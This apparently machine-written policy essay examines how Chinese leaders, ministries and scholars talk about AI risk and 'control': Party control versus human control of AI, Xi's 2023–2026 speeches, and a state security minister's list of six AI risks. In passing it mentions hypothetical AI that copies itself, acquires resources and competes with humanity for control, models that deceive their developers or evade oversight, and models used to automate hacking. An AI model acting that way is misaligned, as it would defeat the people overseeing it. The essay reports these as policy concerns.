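# Chinese official thinking on AI existential risk and on control of the technology

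## Two meanings of control, and who writes about AI risk in China

Chinese leaders, ministries and scholars have written about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) for most of a decade. The Politburo, the inner leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, held its first study session on AI in October 2018. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comment published at Stanford, points out that the leaders already wanted the technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The vocabulary of control has since spread through speeches, technical standards and academic papers. Some foreign readers see in it a fear common among Western AI scientists, that humans will lose control of machines, while others see a ruling party worried about its own control. To judge between these readings, one has to establish what each text means by AI getting out of control, including what is escaping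 and from whom.

Losing control can mean losing control of the AI system itself. In their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Chinese regulators describe a case in which a future system suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources on its own, copies itself and ends up competing with humanity for control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reproduces the passage. The most extreme form of this fear is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Catastrophic risk is less extreme and means very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure, whether or not humanity survives.

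Losing control of AI can also mean losing Party control, which is the Party's command over AI firms, data, content, talent and supply chains. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI. According to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), he warned that adversaries' abuse of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security". He had in mind deepfakes and bots that spread political rumours, foreign agencies that mine Chinese data, and countries ahead in AI that impose technology controls on the rest. In all these cases the AI does what its operators want, and Chen is worried about who those operators are.

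An AI system can raise one of the two fears without the other. A chatbot that frankly explains how Taiwan became a democracy does what its user asked but breaks Chinese content rules, while one that answers every political question to the censors' satisfaction could still deceive its developers. English readers often cannot tell which fear a Chinese author means, because the main Chinese terms cover both.

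### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, explains that it can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the policing of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context does not make the meaning clear.

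Most translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choice affects what readers expect a document to cover. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a draft national standard for chatbots and similar services. Its Chinese drafters used "security" in the English title they supplied. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) preferred "safety" because they thought the draft mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems and says less about deliberate abuse. Yet the appendix's list of main risks opens with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and CSET's own summary describes a standard aimed mostly at content that the Party finds objectionable.

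The standard official formula for acceptable AI, "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), has the same ambiguity. DigiChina's translators rendered the first word as "secure" in 2018, while contributors to its 2025 forum used "safe". The difference looks like a change of policy to an American safety researcher, but the Chinese words had stayed the same. Sheehan judges that for years the context suggested the formula was mainly about national security and sovereign control over AI, and less about the technical safety of the systems.

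"Controllable" has two meanings: that people can stop the machine, or that China can run it without foreign permission. Both appear, a few paragraphs apart, in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency's account of a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. Xi first called for an AI hardware and software base that is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), in a passage about high-end chips and basic software. He later called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. *Zizhu kekong* describes technology free of foreign suppliers and foreign interference. CSET translates it as "autonomously controllable" and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* as "self-controlled", which could lead a newcomer to picture a machine that governs itself.

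Official translators also make choices that are harder to attribute to the language. In the bilingual edition of *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, the Chinese text admits that some key core technologies are still controlled by others (受制于人). The English text omits the clause, so foreign readers miss one of the plainest statements of the fear of dependence. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

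### Loss of control without a settled definition

The Chinese for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控), which can also describe a skidding car or an overheated market. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on it for the Tsinghua glossary, which Tsinghua CISS put on its website in January 2026. He first concedes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI. Writers treat it as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of control as they define it counts as *shikong*.

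Li separates two dimensions of losing control. A system may fail to follow established rules or human intentions, and humans may lose the ability to manage it. Under his proposed definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not pursue the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Either condition suffices, so the definition would cover an ordinary malfunction that an engineer could easily fix, and a chatbot that strays from its content rules. In the narrower usage that matters for comparison with Western debates, a system is out of control only if it does not act as people intend and they also cannot effectively supervise or stop it.

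The rest of the entry uses the term even more broadly. Tsinghua CISS also lists extremists who learn from a model how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons under loss of control, although this is a case of people misusing a tool that works as instructed. The remedies include both a call to guard against risks to human survival and filters that keep a model's output compliant. Li then suggests borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also organises or plans its operations, and "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. Li argues that the tests become usable if an AI system takes the place of the armed group. They measure how tightly someone directs the system, but Li does not settle whether that should be a developer, a user or a state.

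The glossary is part of a Track II dialogue on AI (unofficial talks between experts, often with their governments' knowledge) that CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"), count fourteen rounds and three terminology reports from each side. Li's entry is therefore good evidence of what a Chinese expert will say to American counterparts, but weaker evidence of how officials talk among themselves.

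### Why political security comes first

This vocabulary rests on the "holistic national security concept" (总体国家安全观), which Xi proposed on 15 April 2014. It extends national security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology, data and now AI. The white paper calls it the first strategic theory to become the guiding principle of national security work in the People's Republic. The legislature wrote it into the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). Article 2 lists the regime first among the interests to protect, ahead of sovereignty, territorial integrity and the people's welfare. Article 3 arranges the types of security in a fixed order, with the people's security as the purpose, political security as the foundation and economic security as the basis.

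Political security means the security of the Party's leadership and of the political system. *China's National Security in the New Era* says openly that China must ensure that Party leadership and the socialist system "remain intact". The word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the paper's official English version uses both in one sentence, first for the "safety" of the people and then for "political security".

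When a regulator or minister names threats to the Party before threats from AI itself, he is following a template that law and doctrine set for every field, including food and finance. The order is therefore weak evidence that he personally thinks runaway AI is a lesser danger. A warning about self-copying systems is more informative, because the template does not require one. Chen's article of September 2026 follows the template. In the partial translation by Cowhig (2026), posted as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen begins with Xi's instructions and the holistic concept, then explains Xi's statements on AI under eight headings.

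### Who writes, and for whom

Xi's speeches and the decisions of the Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses, carry the most weight and address the whole party-state apparatus. After the April 2025 study session, Lingua Sinica reports, provincial leaders across China swiftly declared their alignment with Xi's words. Such texts can show that a subject has become a priority and which phrases officials may now use, but seldom which danger the leaders had in mind. For study sessions, outsiders get a news agency's summary rather than a transcript. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, noted that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks" in April 2025 without naming a technology or a concrete scenario.

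Signed articles by ministers come next. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. He published a survey of threats in April 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026), and his September article in a magazine that the internet regulator manages. His readers are officials in his own ministry and in others that compete with it for authority over AI. An article of this kind shows what the ministry wants to guard against and how it interprets the leader's instructions. It also reflects a professional interest, since an intelligence service would weaken its own case for a role in a new technology if it found no foreign involvement. The ministry also has a think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which Lau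 (2025) identifies as the MSS's 11th Bureau. Its analysts write like academics, but their affiliation puts them closer to the ministry than to a university.

Regulators write for companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main online censor and its lead regulator of AI content. It guides TC260, a national standards committee that drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Frameworks. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, firms need the CAC's review before they can offer generative AI to the public, and the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model as too dangerous. A standard that feeds into the review shows what a firm must do, while a voluntary framework shows only that regulators consider a risk worth naming.

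State media reach the public at home and readers abroad, often with different emphases. In the *Global Times*, Ma's *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* ("Generative AI is evolving faster: how to guard against the new challenges") (2026) lists "ideological infiltration" in the same sentence as model defects, opaque mechanisms and privacy leaks, as if they were the same kind of problem. For foreign readers, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) led with Chen's wish for the healthy and orderly development of AI, while Bloomberg led its account of the same article with political stability. Such commentary shows what editors are allowed to print but is poor evidence of what anyone in government intends.

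Scholars say the most about AI risk but have the least authority. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that they are still worth reading because not all policy in China comes from Xi, and experts help to frame it. A few have direct access to the leadership. The computer scientist Gao Wen lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session on AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University did the same in 2025. Academic papers can prove that an argument is available to policymakers and allowed in public, but not that anyone in power accepts it.

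More authoritative sources thus give less detail about AI risk. Xi's statements bind everyone but name no scenario, while a professor may describe a machine takeover step by step without any official authority. A claim about official belief is strongest when an idea can be traced from a paper into a standard or a minister's article with its meaning intact.

### Three readings

The most hopeful reading is that officials share the fear that AI will escape human control. Sheehan argued in 2024 that evidence for this was mounting, and he described concern spreading from scientists towards policy circles. A science ministry committee had already written in 2021 that AI should always stay under human control. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, called Xi's April 2025 remarks the Chinese leader's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns up to then. If this reading is right, we would expect the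 state to spend money and accept delays to find out whether models can deceive their developers or copy themselves, even in work that foreigners don't see.

Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), argues that officials care chiefly about Party control. He relies mainly on a set of CAC standards from March 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standards list 31 risks to test for, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 also had input into the standards, which suggests to Colville that the signatories understood "safety" in the Party's sense. He also put sample questions to approved chatbots, and got an answer from Zhipu's model denying that Taiwan had democratised at all. This is strong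 evidence of what the state enforces but weaker evidence of what officials fear, because censors can write test questions about Taiwan for products already on sale, while there is no agreed test yet for a system that might seek power.

A more cynical reading is that safety language is mainly diplomatic positioning. Warnings about humanity's common fate are easy to make, win friends in poorer countries and make American export controls look selfish. Helen Toner of CSET remarked on how much of the April 2025 readout concerned international engagement and help for the Global South, and the reversed name of CnAISDA also fits this reading. But Singer traces Xi's description of AI as a global public good to a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists worried about AI safety, and takes this as a sign that their ideas are spreading. If the language were only positioning, the gravest warnings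 would be concentrated in English texts and UN speeches, with little in domestic rules to back them up.

All three readings can be partly true. The MSS, a standards committee and a Tsinghua professor may have different motives, and Xi's emergency response system would be as useful against a viral rumour as against a runaway model. Officials can also sincerely fear AI and still use that fear for advantage abroad. The readings imply different responses in hard cases, such as a Chinese model that passes every political test but shows signs of evading its developers' oversight. Officials who cared only about Party control would have no reason to hold such a model back.

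## What Party leaders have said in speeches and decisions

Xi's speeches on AI are much less detailed than that. But his passages on risk grew longer between 2023 and 2026, and their wording changed. The account of a May 2023 security meeting mentioned AI in half a clause, alongside political security. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control, and that measures against loss of control had to keep improving. Foreign analysts disagree about whether he has come to fear runaway AI. Much of their disagreement is over how to interpret a few phrases, the sentences around them and what Chinese editors cut.

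### Half a clause in 2023, an instruction in 2024

Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission on 30 May 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI*, Xinhua reported that the meeting discussed protecting political security and improving "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". This wording doesn't specify a danger, but it groups AI with internet data and places both immediately after political security. The grouping suggests concern about leaks and online content more than about machines with aims of their own. The passages the newspaper quotes don't assign a task to any ministry.

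Xinhua also reported a call to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". The phrase came from a passage about China's national security in general, which said that security problems had become much more complex and severe. It is easy to misread as a reference to AI, because on the same day hundreds of prominent scientists and executives signed a statement in the United States that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The only wording about AI itself that went further came from the Beijing Youth Daily, which added that officials should assess potential risks and then repeated the standard formula.

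The Central Committee went further at its Third Plenum in July 2024, when it told the state to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou quote this clause of the plenum's decision in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The clause does not specify which risks the systems should cover or which agency should run them. Censors who test chatbots and laboratories that check whether models can copy themselves could both claim to be carrying it out.

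### The Politburo session of April 2025

Xi referred to "unprecedented" risks in his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo, which were the first to give safety much space. Wagner and Zhou point out that Xinhua's account had a whole paragraph on it, while such documents usually have a sentence or two. Xi asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines. He did not assign any of this to a named agency. The standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and Wagner and Zhou were unsure whether his remarks would speed up their work.

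The three-part phrase about monitoring, warning and response was new, but similar mechanisms had already appeared in ethics guidelines of 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the National Emergency Response Plan. Xi's drafters may simply have extended to AI the procedures that the state uses for other emergencies. Those procedures would be useful if an AI system escaped its operators' control, but their existence doesn't show that anyone had this scenario in mind.

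Other contributors to the DigiChina forum doubted that the leaders were thinking about the most advanced systems. Helen Toner found the account strikingly similar to earlier Party statements, given how much the technology had changed. It did not mention large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work). The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China expected to win the competition with the United States through adoption of AI and was not in a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership probably saw an "existential" threat in falling behind on AI while Washington was trying to cut China off from advanced chips. This fear is about China's position, and it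 encourages faster development.

Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Premier Li Qiang (not the legal scholar of the same name) later recalled Xi saying, on a visit to Shanghai that April, that AI was advancing rapidly and was on the verge of explosive growth. The Politburo account gives grounds for both alarm and eagerness at that prospect. Johanna Costigan, then at the Paulson Institute, thought it wrong to assume that the Party would forbid AGI for fear of being unable to control it. She expected the leaders to tolerate whatever came to be called AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

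### What Xinhua left out in January 2026

The Politburo returned to new technology on 30 January 2026, in a session on "future industries". The first public account was a Xinhua summary, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). Its very short passage on danger says that officials should explore effective ways to regulate and "guard against related risks".

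In the full Chinese text of his speech, Xi asked for the same systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response as in 2025, but this time he said the state should use them to prepare for new types of risk "such as technology out of control (技术失控), ethical lapses and data abuse". The Chinese term includes *shikong*, the word for loss of control, which Xi used in front of the Politburo almost six months before he used it in Shanghai. Xinhua's editors had reduced all three dangers to "related risks".

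Xi spoke of loss of control in a closed meeting, but the Xinhua summary left it out. Since January 2026, it has been hard to defend analysts' common assumption that a phrase missing from a Xinhua summary is a sign that the leader did not care about the subject. The April 2025 summary, which mentions "unprecedented" risks without specifying them, may have lost something similar. The omission also counts against the theory that Chinese leaders talk about loss of control only to impress foreigners, because a slogan meant for foreigners would naturally have gone in the summary, which they read first.

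The phrase "technology out of control" is limited evidence of Xi's views on AI, because it could apply to any of the industries he was discussing, which included quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots with AI. It also came in the last of his five points, after planning, research, companies and funding. That point opens with a demand to uphold the Party centre's unified leadership and to stop different departments from issuing conflicting policies. Xi was therefore worried about control of both the bureaucracy and the technology in the same paragraph, and the arrangements he wanted would serve both purposes. He did not put a single ministry in charge, and asked for better coordination between ministries and between Beijing and the provinces.

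### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets government priorities up to 2030. The legislature issues the Plan, but its drafters worked from recommendations by the Party's Central Committee, according to the preamble, reprinted in Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026). The Plan can therefore serve as indirect evidence of what the Party leadership wanted done.

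The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) puts its main chapters on AI in a part about building a "Digital China". A section on models and algorithms includes the aim of exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which translators can render as "artificial general intelligence" or, less dramatically, "general-purpose AI", and attaches no warning to that aim. The same section calls for a system to evaluate what models can do, which could help regulators spot dangerous abilities or, just as easily, help companies compare products.

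A passage on regulation two chapters later deals with risk. It lists algorithm registration, transparency, safety assessments and risk management over an AI system's whole life cycle, then repeats Xi's three-part phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It names data misuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information as abuses. The AI chapters do not use the word *shikong*, although Xi had used it before the Politburo only weeks earlier. The three-part phrase had evidently become settled language that drafters could copy from one document to the next, but "technology out of control" had not.

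Elsewhere in the same part, the Plan treats AI as a means of control. It calls for AI to improve the state's early warning, command and decision-making in security work, and lists public order and the policing of cyberspace among AI's uses. Besides addressing safety, the Plan shows that the state expects AI to strengthen its hold on society.

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts thirty mentions of AI in the Plan and finds surprisingly detailed material on governance for a general economic document. It also acknowledges that the three abuses the Plan names are only a small part of the possible risks. It explains that a five-year document has to stay relevant as the technology changes, so general mechanisms are safer to include than specific dangers. This is plausible, but the Plan also names specific technologies, such as agents and swarm intelligence,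 that could become outdated just as quickly.

At the same annual session of the legislature, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks, and the industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people". The legislature's leaders said only that they would strengthen their research on AI law, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* interpreted as a sign that a comprehensive law was not close.

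### Two speeches in July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Xi told a gathering of about 4,300 people, including the members of China's two national academies of science and engineering, that AI and other frontier technologies increasingly showed their "double-edged sword" effect. He asked for ethical standards for AI and the life sciences. Xinhua's summary of this point, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed alongside the full speech, refers to "key fields" without naming AI. Ethics and safety again came last, this time sixth of six points, whereas AI headed the list of frontier fields for major state projects in Xi's first point.

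Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), is unusually good evidence because it is a full speech by Xi on AI alone. Early on, he asked how humans should get along with machines that have begun to think. He then made four points, on open innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. Risk had moved up to second place.

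Under the second point Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked his audience to take its *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生) risks seriously. The official English translation is "inherent and secondary", though *yansheng* can also be translated as "derivative". Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example a flaw that makes a model behave unpredictably. Derivative risks come from its effects on the world. Xi did not define the terms or give examples. He repeated the request for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, adding that these should prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

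That wording makes "controllable" less ambiguous. In one official sense, a chip is controllable if China can make it without foreign permission, but it would be odd to describe such a chip as under *human* control. Xi returned to the subject near the end of the speech, arguing that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent *shikong* (loss of control). In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

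The context complicates each of these statements. Immediately after the sentence about human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but American controls on chip exports are the obvious target. He made this complaint even though he himself put forward the holistic national security concept. In the sentence about *shikong*, Xi also wanted governments to judge precisely how far to regulate, which could justify less regulation as easily as more.

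The official English translation made Xi's speech sound more cautious to foreign listeners than it did in Chinese. Xi claimed that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weighting. A few words later, "safe, reliable and controllable" became "safe, secure and controllable", which covers both meanings of *anquan* (safety and security) but drops "reliable".

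Xi was addressing foreign governments as much as his own, and he gave no Chinese agency a task. His concrete promises were 5,000 training places for developing countries, AI application centres with regional groupings such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for thirty countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still expected domestic consequences, above all more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

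### From the phrase to the belief

The Shanghai speech quickly produced opposite readings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, reports in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", citing his remarks on *shikong* and human control. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) covered the same speech for the Associated Press as an offer of cooperation, and the headline quoted his call for a symphony rather than any warning.

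MIRI's summary is defensible, since people don't ask for measures against something they think impossible. But the memo leaves out the complaint about national security that followed Xi's words on human control, and it cuts the clause about precise regulation from the sentence on *shikong* (loss of control). It also lists scientists' statements about human extinction alongside officials' statements, so readers could easily attribute the scientists' fears to Xi. His speeches of January and July 2026 contain nothing about extinction, superintelligence or AI systems that deceive their makers.

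Arcesati is more careful. In the DigiChina forum, she says the mention of inherent risks may reflect concern about flaws in how models are designed, and that Xi may worry more than before about AI behaving unpredictably. But she sees no clear evidence that the leaders share the worry about alignment, meaning whether an advanced system's goals match its builders' goals. Instead, she thinks an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggests a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgment and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose this kind of control even if its AI systems followed every instruction.

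Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a real change in how Chinese leaders approach AI safety. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only the applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, the problem is nearer, and a country that wants to lead has to show that it takes other people's concerns seriously. Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. She says safety used to come last in leaders' remarks, but it still came last on 8 July, when Xi spoke to Chinese scientists, and rose to second place only in remarks to an international audience.

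Chinese officials used stronger language with foreign audiences before Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries over AI to a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. Both statements fit the view that such talk is partly aimed at foreigners. The strongest evidence against this view is still Xi's January speech, which shows the same concern in a private meeting of the leadership, though he was speaking there about technology in general.

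Repeated phrases in Xi's speeches are weak evidence of his own beliefs. Many people usually work on the wording of leaders' speeches, and reusing an approved phrase is the safe choice. The wording about monitoring, warning and emergency response, for example, has appeared in passages on AI, future industries and science as a whole. New wording is better evidence because somebody had to decide to include it. The phrases "technology out of control" in January and "always under human control" in July are therefore the best evidence that Xi accepts loss of control as a real problem for which the state should prepare.

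Xi's remarks about control are poor evidence that he fears losing control of AI more than falling behind. Development came first in all three of the 2026 speeches, and in Shanghai Xi's first request was for more open source. Schaefer notes that releasing models openly becomes riskier as they become more powerful, but that their popularity abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Once people anywhere can download and modify a model, its developer can't stop every copy. A leader who feared loss of control above all would have found it hard to recommend open source, but Xi did so a minute or two before he asked for AI to remain under human control.

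The 2023 account mentions political security alongside AI. The Shanghai speech does not mention political security, but Chen Yixin did in September, when he explained Xi's views on AI to Chinese officials.

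## What the Ministry of State Security and its think tank write

Chen's article went online on 13 September 2026, on the WeChat account of the CAC's magazine, *China Cyberspace* (中国网信). Its title calls for a strong security barrier for AI and for the technology's healthy and orderly development. Xi had devoted a whole speech to AI in July, so World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026) ("China's state security minister warns") is wrong to call the article Beijing's highest-level statement so far on the security risks of AI. World Journal also calls it the most detailed, and Chen does go into more detail than Xi, who named no adversary or product. Chen writes about deepfakes, malware, careless users and two American models. The ministry he heads oversees both China's intelligence services and its secret police, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

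### How Chen presents Xi's guidance

Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) ("State security minister Chen Yixin writes on AI governance") reproduces Chen's opening paragraph, in which he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between major powers. He then quotes Xi's instruction to keep a firm hold on the initiative in developing and governing AI. The Chinese word for initiative, *zhudongquan* (主动权), is close to "the upper hand". Chen uses it again in the last risk he describes, where he says whoever has the better algorithms holds the initiative on the battlefield. In both places, the word refers to control in a contest between states, not control over machines that resist their operators.

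Of his eight headings on Xi's statements, the first two are about growth. According to Cowhig's translation, the first treats AI as a strategic industry, because those who seize the opportunities of such new sectors "will grasp the pulse of the times". The second is about policy, which should promote self-reliance, emphasise applications and use the state's ability to mobilise resources across the whole country. It describes innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". Values first appear in the third heading, under which AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and help with practical problems such as education and health care.

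Chen left security where it was on the list, although a minister of state security could have been expected to move it up. This part of the article is weak evidence of his ministry's own thinking, because he is passing on the leader's instructions and has little freedom to rearrange them. The same would be true of anything he repeated here about human control. The risks he lists next are better evidence, because Chen had to choose which ones to include.

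### The six risks

JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) ("China's minister of state security: AI development brings six major risks and challenges"), on a Chinese financial website, reprints the list. Each heading starts with a matching adverb. For example, AI "systemically" affects political security, "disruptively" upgrades cyberattack and defence, and "fundamentally" changes military struggle. This style is common in Party documents, and the adverbs are not technical terms. "Systemically", for instance, does not refer to systemic risk in the engineering or banking sense.

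Chen puts political security first, as the template requires. He begins with figures on AI use in China, where by June 2026 more than 500 million people were using AI products and models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text in which they read and write) a day. He then warns that enemies are using AI to produce rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and stir up hostility. He calls the results "public opinion warfare" and "cognitive warfare" against China, and so presents false posts as part of a foreign campaign.

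Chen describes three ways secrets could leave the country. First, foreign intelligence agencies use AI to crawl websites, mine data and build profiles of people. Second, Chinese users with too little awareness of security put sensitive material into foreign AI products. Third, secrets could leak through open-source agent tools (programs that carry out tasks on a user's device). His example is "Lobster" (龙虾), which became wildly popular in China in the first half of 2026. He says such tools have "structural" problems, including that outsiders can remotely take over their administrative rights on the device. An ordinary office worker could act on the warnings about foreign products and agent tools, which fits the ministry's role in public education.

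The fourth risk concerns countries that lead in AI theory, model design and computing power. Chen accuses them of using national security as a pretext for entity lists (registers of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions), technology controls, monopolies over standards and closed-source ecosystems. He names no country, but *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) ("China's state security minister Chen Yixin raises six AI risks"), in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, takes the passage as criticism of the United States. The harm here comes from China getting too little of the technology, or getting it too late, rather than from anything AI itself does.

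This complaint partly conflicts with the rest of the list. Chen warns that AI lowers the skill and money needed for a cyberattack, yet he objects when other countries keep their technology closed. If a developer published a model that was very good at finding software flaws, more people could attack Chinese power grids and banks. He also criticises structural faults in open-source agents one paragraph before he criticises closed-source ecosystems. These positions are easier to reconcile if Chen is mainly concerned with who has the advantage than if he wants nobody to have dangerous abilities.

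The fifth risk, to social governance, covers the widest mix of problems. Chen mentions opaque algorithms, poisoned (deliberately corrupted) training data, the amplification of existing social bias, and the loss of public trust when companies misuse personal information. He also says that automated decisions make it hard to determine who is responsible. He is most worried that AI has advanced faster than laws, ethical principles and regulators, which makes effective constraints difficult to build. These problems can arise without a foreign enemy, unlike most of those in the article.

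Chen ends with war, arguing that victory increasingly depends on algorithms that perceive, judge and strike more precisely. His example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to combine intelligence, support decisions, recognise targets and shape opinion. He thinks AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one. He doesn't mention the dangers that arms-control specialists usually raise, such as a system that picks the wrong target or escalates a crisis before a commander can step in. Readers could take the passage as a warning, but also as an argument for buying more military AI.

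### Why Chen names Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Chen's passage on cyberattack names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but not the companies. He calls them large models that American technology companies recently launched, wording that HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* ("State security minister lists six AI risks") quotes. Chen describes the two models as markers (标志) of a new stage of "vulnerability industrialization, fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI", in Martin's translation. He says that some countries and organisations can now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a route of attack and complete complicated hacking tasks, and that this puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

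Chen does not claim that anyone has used either model against China. As Martin points out, he cites only what the models can do. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the warning shows that China regards foreign AI models as a direct threat, according to a New York Times report cited by World Journal. That fits Chen's complaint about Chinese users who feed sensitive data to foreign products. It goes a little too far on cyberattacks, because Chen warns about what some countries and organisations could do with such models and does not accuse either developer of an attack.

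Naming the models lets Chen give officials a concrete example of a change that is otherwise hard to picture, and place the source of the danger in America. He could have made the same technical point with a Chinese case. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software vulnerabilities with a high degree of automation. The company said that the group had found several zero-day flaws (flaws a product's makers don't yet know about) in a major security product, and that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Chen may have finished his article by then, but he also doesn't discuss China's own offensive cyber operations, which Western researchers have repeatedly identified and Beijing routinely denies.

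Chen's account of what AI can do to computer networks is close to that of his Western counterparts, although he would expect different attackers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months rather than years. Martin says that vulnerability reports have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet observed a matching increase in attacks.

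### Remedies that begin with the Party

Chen's first remedy is the Party's overall leadership. Taiwan's United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026) ("Mainland state security minister warns of six AI threats") reports that he wants the Party to manage the internet and data, and so turn its strength as a leader into effective governance of AI. The principle of Party leadership gives officials a reason to intervene in almost anything an AI company does, but it offers no method for keeping a powerful model from deceiving its developers.

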